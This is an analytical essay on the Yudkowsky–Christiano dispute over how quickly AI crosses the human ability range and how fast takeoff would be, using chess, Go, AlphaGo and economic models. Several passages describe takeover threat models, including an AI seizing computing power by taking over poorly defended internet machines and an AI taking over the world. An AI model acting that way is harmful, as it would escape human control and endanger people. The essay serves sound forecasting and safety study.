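# Is the gap between an ordinary mind and Einstein small for AI? Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky

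## Yudkowsky's 2008 scale of intelligence and what it was taken to imply

The "village idiot and Einstein" scale is a diagram published in May 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It places a dull person and a genius close together on a line that runs from mice to minds far beyond any human. Many readers inferred that once AI could match the dull person, it would match the genius almost immediately. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, disagrees. He argues that AI improves gradually and would spend years within the range of human ability on many tasks.

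The dispute involves two periods that are easy to confuse. The *human range* on a task runs from the performance of a weak or untrained person to that of the best person alive. In chess, it runs from a beginner to the world champion. The *crossing time* is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI could take forty years to cross the human range and then a month to far exceed it, or the reverse, so evidence about the crossing time does not necessarily apply to takeoff.

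### The scales

Yudkowsky had been showing the diagram in lectures since at least 2006. His 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *My Childhood Role Model*, has three versions of it. One is the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot at the left end to Einstein at the right, because people deal socially only with other people. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial. His preferred scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein towards the left, with the last two almost touching, and continues to the right. He attributes the remaining scale to some academics who talk about transhumanism, the idea that technology could carry people past their present limits, and cites the researcher Carl Shulman as his source. It spaces seven figures evenly: mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein. Putting Einstein beyond the transhuman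 is presumably a joke.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had taken something like the academics' view at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He looked at the diagram and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky, who counted Hofstadter among his childhood heroes, writes that he was speechless. He attributes the disagreement to a "cultural gap". At twelve he had come across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and he had since pictured such things on the right-hand side of the scale. He admits that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy.

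Yudkowsky does not report Hofstadter's reasons, and the objection is better than he allows if the line measures what minds can do. Einstein produced general relativity, while the village idiot, like the chimpanzee, could produce no physics at all. The diagram cannot settle the matter because its line has no units. A commenter on the original post raised this problem and distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky granted that these were different scales and that his arrangement was less obvious for accomplishments, but he doubted that the two would diverge very much. He replied that anyone can invent a measure that puts Einstein far above everyone else, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He was interested in whatever in a mind generates accomplishments. A clone of Einstein locked in an asylum, for example,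 would have the same brain but a much poorer record.

Yudkowsky's own case starts from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". The *design distance* between two minds is how much they differ in construction rather than performance. Yudkowsky argues that this distance is tiny between two people compared with the distance between a person and a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein and the idiot apart.

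The list of brain parts does not prove this, since chimpanzees and mice also have all three. Evolutionary history is better evidence. The human and chimpanzee lines have had six million years or more to diverge, whereas all living people belong to a species that Yudkowsky puts at about a hundred thousand years old.

Yudkowsky also argued that there is a lot of room above Einstein. In his account, human brains evolved for chasing deer across the savanna and arguing over shares of the meat, and they are poorly suited to science. They need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month, but nobody comes close to that. Yudkowsky compared Einstein's physics to a record-breaking car made of Jello, which would be impressive but wouldn't show how fast a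 car can go. In a follow-up, *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008), he suggested that other brilliant people mostly fell short of Einstein because they failed to choose an important problem, find a good angle on it and persist for years, though he conceded that not everyone has the potential to be Einstein.

### From brain design to speed

Three claims have gone about together under the name of this diagram:

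- (a) There is vast room for intelligence above Einstein.
- (b) Human brains are nearly alike in design.
- (c) AI will cross the human range quickly.

In the 2008 essay Yudkowsky states (a) and (b). He gives no dates or rate of progress there, and he does not discuss how developers would get an AI from one level to the next. Inferring (c) from (b) requires a further premise, that a small design distance means little work for AI developers. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes this step explicit. It treats performance and development effort as separate quantities, and notes that people who argue that the range of human performance is narrow sometimes infer that AI needs little development effort to cross it.

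The premise has some appeal if developers reach human-level AI by building something much like a human brain, because the tweaks that separate Einstein from the idiot would then be small. But developers would still have to find those tweaks, which could be hard even though they are small. The premise is weaker still if developers reach the idiot's level with a very different kind of program, because the similarity of two human brains is then a poor guide to how hard the program is to improve. Similar brains can also perform very differently, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued.

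Many readers drew that inference anyway. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander described the forecast as he had understood it. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knew it could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein on 2 January. Alexander, who had written an introduction to the risks of superintelligent AI, recalled finding this "really convincing" when he first heard it.

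Yudkowsky had given such readers some encouragement. In a book chapter, also from 2008, he wrote that AI might appear to jump sharply only because people mistake the idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the scale. He described an AI that slowly passes mice and chimpanzees and then crosses the gap in about a month, though he did not expect exactly this, because he did not think a self-improving AI would advance at a slow, steady pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought this picture to a much wider public. When Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance, he was again referring to how long AI takes to cross it.

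A simple formula shows what the forecast requires:

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ rate of progress

Suppose the human range on some task is ten units wide and AI improves at a steady rate. AI crosses the range in ten years at one unit a year, or in a week at ten units a week. The width of the range and the steadiness of progress therefore don't determine whether the crossing is fast.

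If AI progresses at a constant rate, the time it takes to cross each gap is proportional to the gap's width. In Alexander's calendar, AI takes ten years, or about 3,650 days, to get from the chimpanzee to the average person, and one day to get from the average person to Einstein. The first gap must then be about 3,650 times as wide as the second. If it were only ten times as wide, the step to Einstein would take a year. The line has no units, so nobody can read either ratio off it. The units would also have to measure developers' work, so the argument would still need the missing premise.

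Alexander then showed that other numbers can easily lead to the opposite conclusion. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a chimpanzee scores 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that starts from zero and takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's score gains four points a year. At that rate it needs another 45 years to reach Einstein's (Alexander rounds this to fifty), including more than 37 years to get there from the village idiot's.

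He invented those scores, but the same problem arises with a real measure. The encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points against two). Alexander did not know which comparison to prefer, and the diagram does not show which one to use.

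### The forecast of weeks or hours

Yudkowsky did make a forecast about speed, on other grounds. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, his fellow writer on Overcoming Bias, in a long series of posts that MIRI published as an e-book in 2013. Yudkowsky expected that at some point a single AI would become far more capable than anything else around, within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He called this event "FOOM". In *Stuck In Throat* (2008), Hanson described the position under debate as the claim that an AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week.

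The forecast depends on self-improvement, which Yudkowsky explained by comparing two bond investors. The first invests a constant sum and never reinvests the returns, so he gains at a constant rate, *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the gain, *t* is time and *m* is the rate of return. The second reinvests the returns and gains faster the more he has, so d*y*/d*t* = *my* and his money grows exponentially, as with compound interest. Human researchers of fixed ability who work on AI resemble the first investor, while an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking resembles the second, because every gain in ability helps it find the next.

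Yudkowsky did not think a real AI would follow such a tidy curve. He argued that a process applied to itself in this way should either peter out or explode, and that only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would produce something in between. LessWrong's summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of 1 December 2008, puts the likelihood of anything like human-scale progress at "unbelievably low".

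The bond equation cannot support so strong a conclusion. Ability doubles every 35 years if *m* is 2 per cent a year and every week if *m* is 36 a year, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either value. Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a high one. Processors of the day ran at some two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. An AI might also suddenly gain a great deal of computing power, for instance by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet. He offered these as qualitative considerations and declined to calculate a trajectory from them. He also did not insist on a week. In a list of his positions from December 2008, he wrote that a rise lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument.

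In the formula, all of this concerns the rate of progress. It would hold equally well if the human range were wide, and it doesn't settle how long AI would take to cross that range. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, although he allowed that the cascade might begin at a more primitive level. AI theory already requires ability in the upper part of the human range. If self-improvement takes hold only there, AI could spend decades climbing from the village idiot to the AI researcher at the pace its human developers set, and then surpass Einstein within a week. The whole crossing would be fast only if self-improvement took hold near the bottom of the range.

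In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) posed a set of open questions about how strongly ability feeds back into further ability. He called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and remarked that the questions had so far received little attention.

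## Christiano's objection, 2018 to 2022: AI would move slowly through the human range

Christiano made his most direct statement about how quickly AI would cross the human range in a text chat with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021. He said that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, whereas "it's likely that we will move slowly through the human range on many tasks". MIRI collected the exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) with other written debates as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

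The reasons behind the remark come mostly from the essay the two men were discussing, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). In it, Christiano argued that AI would transform the world through continuous acceleration rather than a sudden breakthrough by a small group. The essay is about takeoff, so it bears only indirectly on how long AI would take to cross the human range. Still, if AI becomes more useful in small steps, it should spend some time at each level of ability, including the human ones.

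### The case for gradual progress

Christiano's basic argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as great as those of the smarter one. The first premise is close to a truism, and Yudkowsky mostly criticized the second.

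Christiano defended this view on economic grounds. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of absurd profits. Competition brings each advance forward to the earliest date it is profitable.

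He also rejected a common picture of early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks to nothing. On that picture, takeoff starts when AI crosses a "universality threshold", beyond which it can go on learning by itself to any level. Christiano replied that developers try to make even their early systems as useful as possible. If universality is so valuable, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. AI would then cross the threshold well below human level. Yudkowsky found this very plausible as a point about technology, but he denied that it guarantees years of delay, since developers might then put a hundred times as much computing power into the first universal system. Such a system might also have strengths that no early human had, such as precise arithmetic and the ability to write code.

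Christiano proposed a test for "slow takeoff" based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the recent rate of 3 or 4 per cent, output takes roughly twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. AI Impacts compares this test with Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" is closest to Bostrom's "moderate". Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano, though he expected a slow takeoff, gave a fast one about one chance in three.

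*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop slowly and still fail the test. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest stands still. World output then goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, although it had not doubled over any earlier four-year interval. AI has grown at the same rate throughout, but it was too small a part of the total for the growth to show.

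Yudkowsky disliked the test for another reason. He expected regulation to keep AI out of most of the economy, so that growth would stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. The test is also a poor measure of the time AI takes to cross the human range, which can be long even if takeoff is fast.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the step from chimpanzees to humans the best argument against him. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have science and spacecraft. If AI developers can make a similar step, they might triple the size of a nearly useless system, adjust it slightly, and get one that takes over the world.

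He answers that chimpanzees did not survive by inventing technology, doing science or building up a culture, so natural selection did little to make them good at any of these. Simple changes might therefore have greatly improved them, but selection had not favored those changes earlier. Evolution also does not select for skills because they will matter to distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even though groups of humans gain enormously from it.

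Christiano concluded that progress tends to be continuous on whatever a process is optimising and can be abrupt on everything else. Scientific ability was a side effect of evolution, so it could appear abruptly. AI developers, he argued, will optimise for usefulness directly, so usefulness should rise steadily. They would never leave an AI one small change away from being good at science, as chimpanzees were, because they would already have been trying to make it good at science.

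Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that some small changes in a mind's design bring large gains in ability. Natural selection works by adding genes, he argued, and not very many of them separate humans from chimpanzees. Yet those few additions brought competence in a huge number of fields at once, including nuclear engineering, which no ancestor had practised. He accused Christiano of explaining away the one known example and then assuming smooth progress by default again. He conceded that modern AI methods might follow a smoother path, because they pick up many shallow patterns from large amounts of data.

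I find neither argument decisive.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that such gains exist, but not that developers will find them suddenly. Christiano's argument explains why evolution missed them for so long, but it holds only if developers are much better than evolution at finding them.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined that requirement in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split Christiano's answer into two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He gave the first a 50 per cent chance and the second 30 per cent.

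He doubts the first claim because culture may be of little use to an animal that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first mistake comes, on average, at learner number 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. At 95 per cent, it comes at number 20. A small improvement in copying thus doubles how long a skill lasts, so the value of culture could rise sharply even under a process that selected for culture from the start.

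On the second claim, Ngo recalled that AI researchers had largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Researchers could neglect another good idea for years, and it might then have a much larger effect when someone tried it with far more computing power. Developers may also be unable to train for exactly the abilities they want. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because the chimpanzee case covers a small part of what matters.

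### Cheetahs and the "pile of G"

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed evolution again on 4 November 2021, in a chat published the following February. Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a mysterious product, "G", that brains manufacture. G can be used to make other things, but it takes a lot of G to make anything better than the competition does. A thousand years ago humans were still slower than cheetahs, and they needed much more G before they could build faster machines.

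He then imagined an investor who owns "Cheetahs Inc." and wants faster runners. Unlike natural selection, this investor can copy any rival's successful tricks. But the investor would still spend his money on muscles and tendons, envy falcons, and ignore humans until very late. In the same way, companies might invest heavily in specialised AI and put little into the research that leads to general intelligence, because its early products are bad at every job that pays. Christiano's argument from competition would then fail, since it assumes heavy investment in the technology that eventually matters.

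Christiano accepted the story about running but thought it was about the wrong job. In the analogy, outrunning a cheetah corresponds to working as a better robot. He cared about when AI could replace the people who design robots, which has no counterpart in the analogy because evolution involved no designers for humans to replace. He argued that the general line of AI "is mediocre before it is great", and that the mediocre version would already be extremely valuable for speeding up research, so it would attract investment even if it made a poor robot.

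Yudkowsky answered that once AI replaces the designers, the world is about to end or has already ended. Christiano wanted to know whether that stage comes an hour before an AI that can take over the world, or two years before. The cheetah comparison can't settle this, because nothing in the history of cheetahs corresponds to that stage.

The two also disagreed about how early a good brain becomes useful. Christiano thought a human brain in an elephant's body would, with practice, beat an ordinary elephant even without tools. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and wondered whether the whole disagreement depended on it. If a little general intelligence helps with most tasks, AI should be middling at them for some time. If general intelligence helps only in large amounts, AI could stay near the bottom of the human range for years and then climb through it quickly.

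### The crossover point

When Yudkowsky asked for his ten-year predictions, Christiano described a *crossover point* in each field, when AI contributes as much as the people working in it. He proposed estimating the speed of takeoff from how long AI then takes to double its impact. He expected this to take about a year, rather than weeks.

Suppose people's output stays fixed at 1 and AI's output doubles every year:

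| Years from crossover | AI's output | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1/8 | 11% |
| −1 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |

AI's share rises from 11 to 89 per cent in six years. With a doubling time of one week, the same change would take six weeks. How long the change takes therefore depends on the doubling time, which Christiano argued was likely to be long.

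Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its own ability in ten seconds. An AI that improved itself as fast as people were improving it would already match them, and it would come earlier. AI should therefore take over the work when the two speeds are about equal, so progress at the crossover should be roughly as fast as it was just before.

Progress would then accelerate. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If every doubling took half as long as the last, the whole infinite series would fit into twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Real bottlenecks would interrupt it at some point, but his "slow" scenario still ends in very rapid change. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely, however, if people refused to use AI for AI research, or could not,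 and then suddenly started.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speeds compared in the argument. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. These measures work for a single task, but Christiano acknowledged that it is harder to combine them into a speed for AI as a whole.

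### The reactor and the missing 5 per cent

Yudkowsky also objected that a steady change in a cause can produce a sudden change in its effect. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation, so one neutron becomes *kⁿ* after *n* generations. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky compared this with self-improvement in AI. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might come a month or even an hour before the great one.

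The analogy is good evidence that thresholds exist, but weaker evidence about speed. At *k* = 1.001, the neutron population needs about 693 generations to double, which takes little time in a reactor because generations are very short. If a generation of AI improvements took a week, the same doubling would take thirteen years.

A reactor below the threshold also multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If human researchers are the outside source, AI would greatly amplify their work before it could manage without them, much as Christiano expected. The length of that period depends on how fast *k* rises, which can't be worked out from the analogy.

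Yudkowsky also attacked what he saw as the intuition behind the essay, that a design with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the impact. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology, yet they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about percentages of technology. He claimed that whatever a world-ending AI can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. He argued that if one AI could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, another could have done so in a month several years before, so the slower explosion would have happened first.

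Many of Yudkowsky's examples are about AI's impact, whereas the human range is about its performance. A translation program could improve steadily from poor to excellent, then take over the market in a year once it was good enough to replace professionals. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, who models AI progress from trends in computing power, distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly its effect on the world grows. He notes that deployment decisions and bottlenecks matter much more to its effect than to its abilities.

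### Gradual progress can still be fast

Christiano's arguments give good reason to expect AI to pass through intermediate levels of ability on tasks where many people are paying for better performance, but they do not show that it will stay at those levels for years. By the formula for crossing time, that would also require the human range to be wide or progress to be slow.

Scott Alexander argues in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that continuous progress can still be fast, just as the face of Everest is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

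Even if AI's usefulness doubles every year, the time it takes to cross the human range depends on the task. It would take one year if the best person is twice as productive as a weak one, and about ten years if the best is a thousand times as productive. The crossover point does not show how wide the range is, because it compares the total output of AI with that of people, not the weakest person with the strongest.

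Christiano once tried to estimate a distance similar to the one in Yudkowsky's diagram. A reader of the 2018 essay had asked about average people and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was roughly the same size as theirs. Christiano answered that his argument about evolution still applied but was somewhat weaker in this case, because evolution had come closer to selecting for technological aptitude in humans than in chimpanzees.

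He then used running as a comparison. In one half-marathon, finishing times had a standard deviation of more than 10 per cent, so he treated an exceptional person as about 50 per cent faster than a normal one. The land speed record rose from 40 miles an hour in 1898 to 450 in 1964, which amounts to six gains of about 50 per cent. Christiano took eight years as typical for one such gain. If information technology improves ten times as fast as heavy industry, AI would go from a normal person to von Neumann in about 0.8 years.

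Christiano admitted the comparison seemed to undermine his own point and said the exercise was turning into a parody of itself. Running speed is a poor stand-in for scientific ability, and the factor of ten is a guess. But even assuming steady progress throughout, the estimate is that AI would cross the human range in less than a year. Christiano preferred to look at how well AI does a particular task now and how fast it is improving, which requires a scale that covers both people and machines.

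## What chess, Go and AlphaGo showed

Chess and Go have scales of this kind, because people and programs can play each other. The *Elo* system gives every player a rating, and the difference *d* between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives a chance of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 per cent.

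### How long AI took to cross the human range

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The period starts in 1957, when a program supposedly played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating. That figure comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The period ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above both the best human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851, and the human record as of 2020, 2882. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not show that a program is the stronger player overall. Ending the period with that match would shorten it to 40 years.

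AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) based the starting date on informed guesses, because early programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. The end date is when AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A newer version then won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke. Grace reasoned that if the older version could win even 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the newer one would win at least half of its games against him.

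AI also took decades to move through the human range in two other games, English draughts and the strategy video game StarCraft. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) ends its timeline with the program Chinook's match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after six draws. The timeline in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends with a win over a strong professional, so AI may not have reached the top of the range by then.

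| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | December 2018 (strong professional) | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 (trained person) | 3 years |

The exception is ImageNet, a test in which a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19 per cent. AI passed that level in 2012, with 15.3 per cent. The lowest human error rate was 5.1 per cent, from the better of two people who had practised for an earlier study. A program reached 4.5 per cent in 2015.

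Nobody trains for years to become an ImageNet champion, so the top of this range is probably too low and the crossing time too short. Still, AI took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, so it spent far longer below the human range than inside it, much as in Yudkowsky's diagram. In chess, AI spent longer inside the human range than below it, since the first complete program apparently already played like a beginner.

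Progress in chess was also fairly steady. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports a gain of about 50 Elo a year between 1985 and 2007. Faster computers explain part of this. A sixfold increase in speed let a program look one move further ahead, which was worth about 200 Elo in tests from the 1970s. If speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes about 5.2 years, so hardware alone would add some 39 points a year. The gain from each extra move shrinks for stronger programs, and better software helped too. But the time chess programs took to cross the human range clearly depended a lot on how fast chips improved, which has nothing to do with how similar human brains are.

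### Similar brains, different performance

Grace's explanation for the wide range of human ability starts with harmful mutations. New ones arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people always carry some. If these mutations affect thinking, people will differ in ability even though their brains share a design. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives the extreme case of a brain-dead person, whose brain is built much like a healthy one, but that similarity does not make it easy to get an AI from the first level to the second.

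On this account, the village idiot's mind may be close to Einstein's, but with some faults. A program that performs at the idiot's level is not a faulty version of Einstein's mind, so its developer may have to invent everything it lacks instead of repairing faults.

Scott Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he asked why the gap between a mouse and an average person should not still be much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein, and he considered several alternative explanations.

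Perhaps brains are not built for chess. Alexander imagined a girl whose expensive gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. A weak chess player might be using the brain in a similarly wasteful way, while a master has access to more of its power. But driving relies on skills that brains are built for, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

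Another possibility is that programs are superhuman at some parts of a task and very poor at others, so their average falls somewhere in the human range. Alexander found it surprising that this should happen so often. A reader suggested in the comments that it does because people stage contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. This selection is also a problem for the list of crossing times. AI Impacts had not looked into arithmetic, for example, where machines may have crossed the human range very quickly.

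Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range is enormous. Humans may be so far above other animals that a person can lose a great deal of ability and still be well ahead of a chimpanzee. He compared this with whales, noting that two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. He felt the suggestion couldn't be true, though he had no firm objection. If evolution produced so much intelligence so quickly, then intelligence should be easy to scale up, and that did not fit the hard work that went into chess programs and self-driving cars. If scaling up is easy, AI could cross even a very wide human range quickly.

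### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

The history of Go can support either side, depending on the starting date. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it eleven extra stones at the start. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. But no program had beaten a professional in an even game until about five months before that match, when AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

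The step from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee covered a small part of the range of human skill. The version that beat Lee was rated about 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui, which was itself about 2,700 points above GnuGo, an older program that played like a middling amateur. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, however, even those 600 points would have taken three years. Similarly, on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, but AI Impacts thought the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

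Like earlier programs, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations of the game. Silver, Huang and colleagues added one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). They trained the first on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself.

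AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that after three hours of training it greedily captured stones, as a beginner would, and that after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A single training run had therefore crossed the human range in under two days, though researchers had needed decades to make such a run possible.

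### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the size of AlphaGo's jump in September 2021, in a chat with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. The three later published the chat. Christiano first measured progress in stones. One stone is roughly one amateur rank, or 230 Elo, and Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year. He thought the first AlphaGo was close to schedule and its best successor was five or six years ahead, after allowing for extra computing power.

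He then repeated the calculation in Elo. The trend was about 200 points a year, and he put the best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

- progress made: 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years' worth
- time taken: about 5 years, from 2012 to 2017
- lead over the trend: 16 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware used during play, and a further amount because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences. This left him with an estimate of seven to nine years, but he later gave ten as his best guess and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

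He called the best system AlphaZero, but the paper he cited is the one on AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's two papers give these ratings:

| Program | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone, at 200 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015 version) | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 6 years |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 | 9 years |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 15 years |
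| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 16 years |

Christiano's figure of 3,200 points is close to the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, the strongest of the rival programs. But that version of Crazy Stone dates from 2015, not 2012. If he used it as his baseline, 16 years' worth of progress took about two years, and the lead before any deductions was 14 years instead of 11. A program from 2012 would presumably have been weaker, so starting there gives a similar answer. The first AlphaGo also looks further ahead of schedule than he thought, since it was six years' worth of progress ahead of a rival from the same year.

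Hardware explains little of that first jump. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, but AlphaGo on a single machine was rated only 250 points lower. It is harder to rule out that the ratings are exaggerated. Silver and colleagues used the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie their scale to human players, but had no such check on the top two ratings in the table. Christiano's figure of ten years therefore seems reasonable, and may be low.

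Forecasters call a jump worth this many years of earlier progress a *discontinuity*. But more than 1,400 of the 3,256 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero lie above the version that beat Lee, so they are evidence of how quickly AI advanced beyond the human range.

### A broken trend or a neglected game?

Yudkowsky thought the trend had plainly broken, because going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was a huge leap by his sense of the game. He suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure, such as stones, that made the leap seem predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed amount of Elo, and that the graph behind his trend predated AlphaGo. That answers the specific charge, but Yudkowsky's wider worry about choosing measures after the fact has some support from chess. One list of chess ratings shows steady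 gains up to 2007, while another shows nearly all the progress after 2006 coming in a single jump.

Christiano accepted that the jump was large but explained it by "extremely little investment in playing better go". Few people had worked on the problem before a large laboratory put far more engineering into it than anyone had. As a technology grows more valuable, he argued, more people work on it and find most of the easy improvements, so jumps become smaller and rarer. He agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaGo's successors had, but he expected work on AI that improves AI to be much better funded than work on Go.

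The argument is plausible, but it is less reassuring about individual tasks than about AI as a whole. AI developers have given little attention to many kinds of human work. If a large laboratory started working on one of them, AI might cross the range of human ability there as abruptly as it passed Go professionals.

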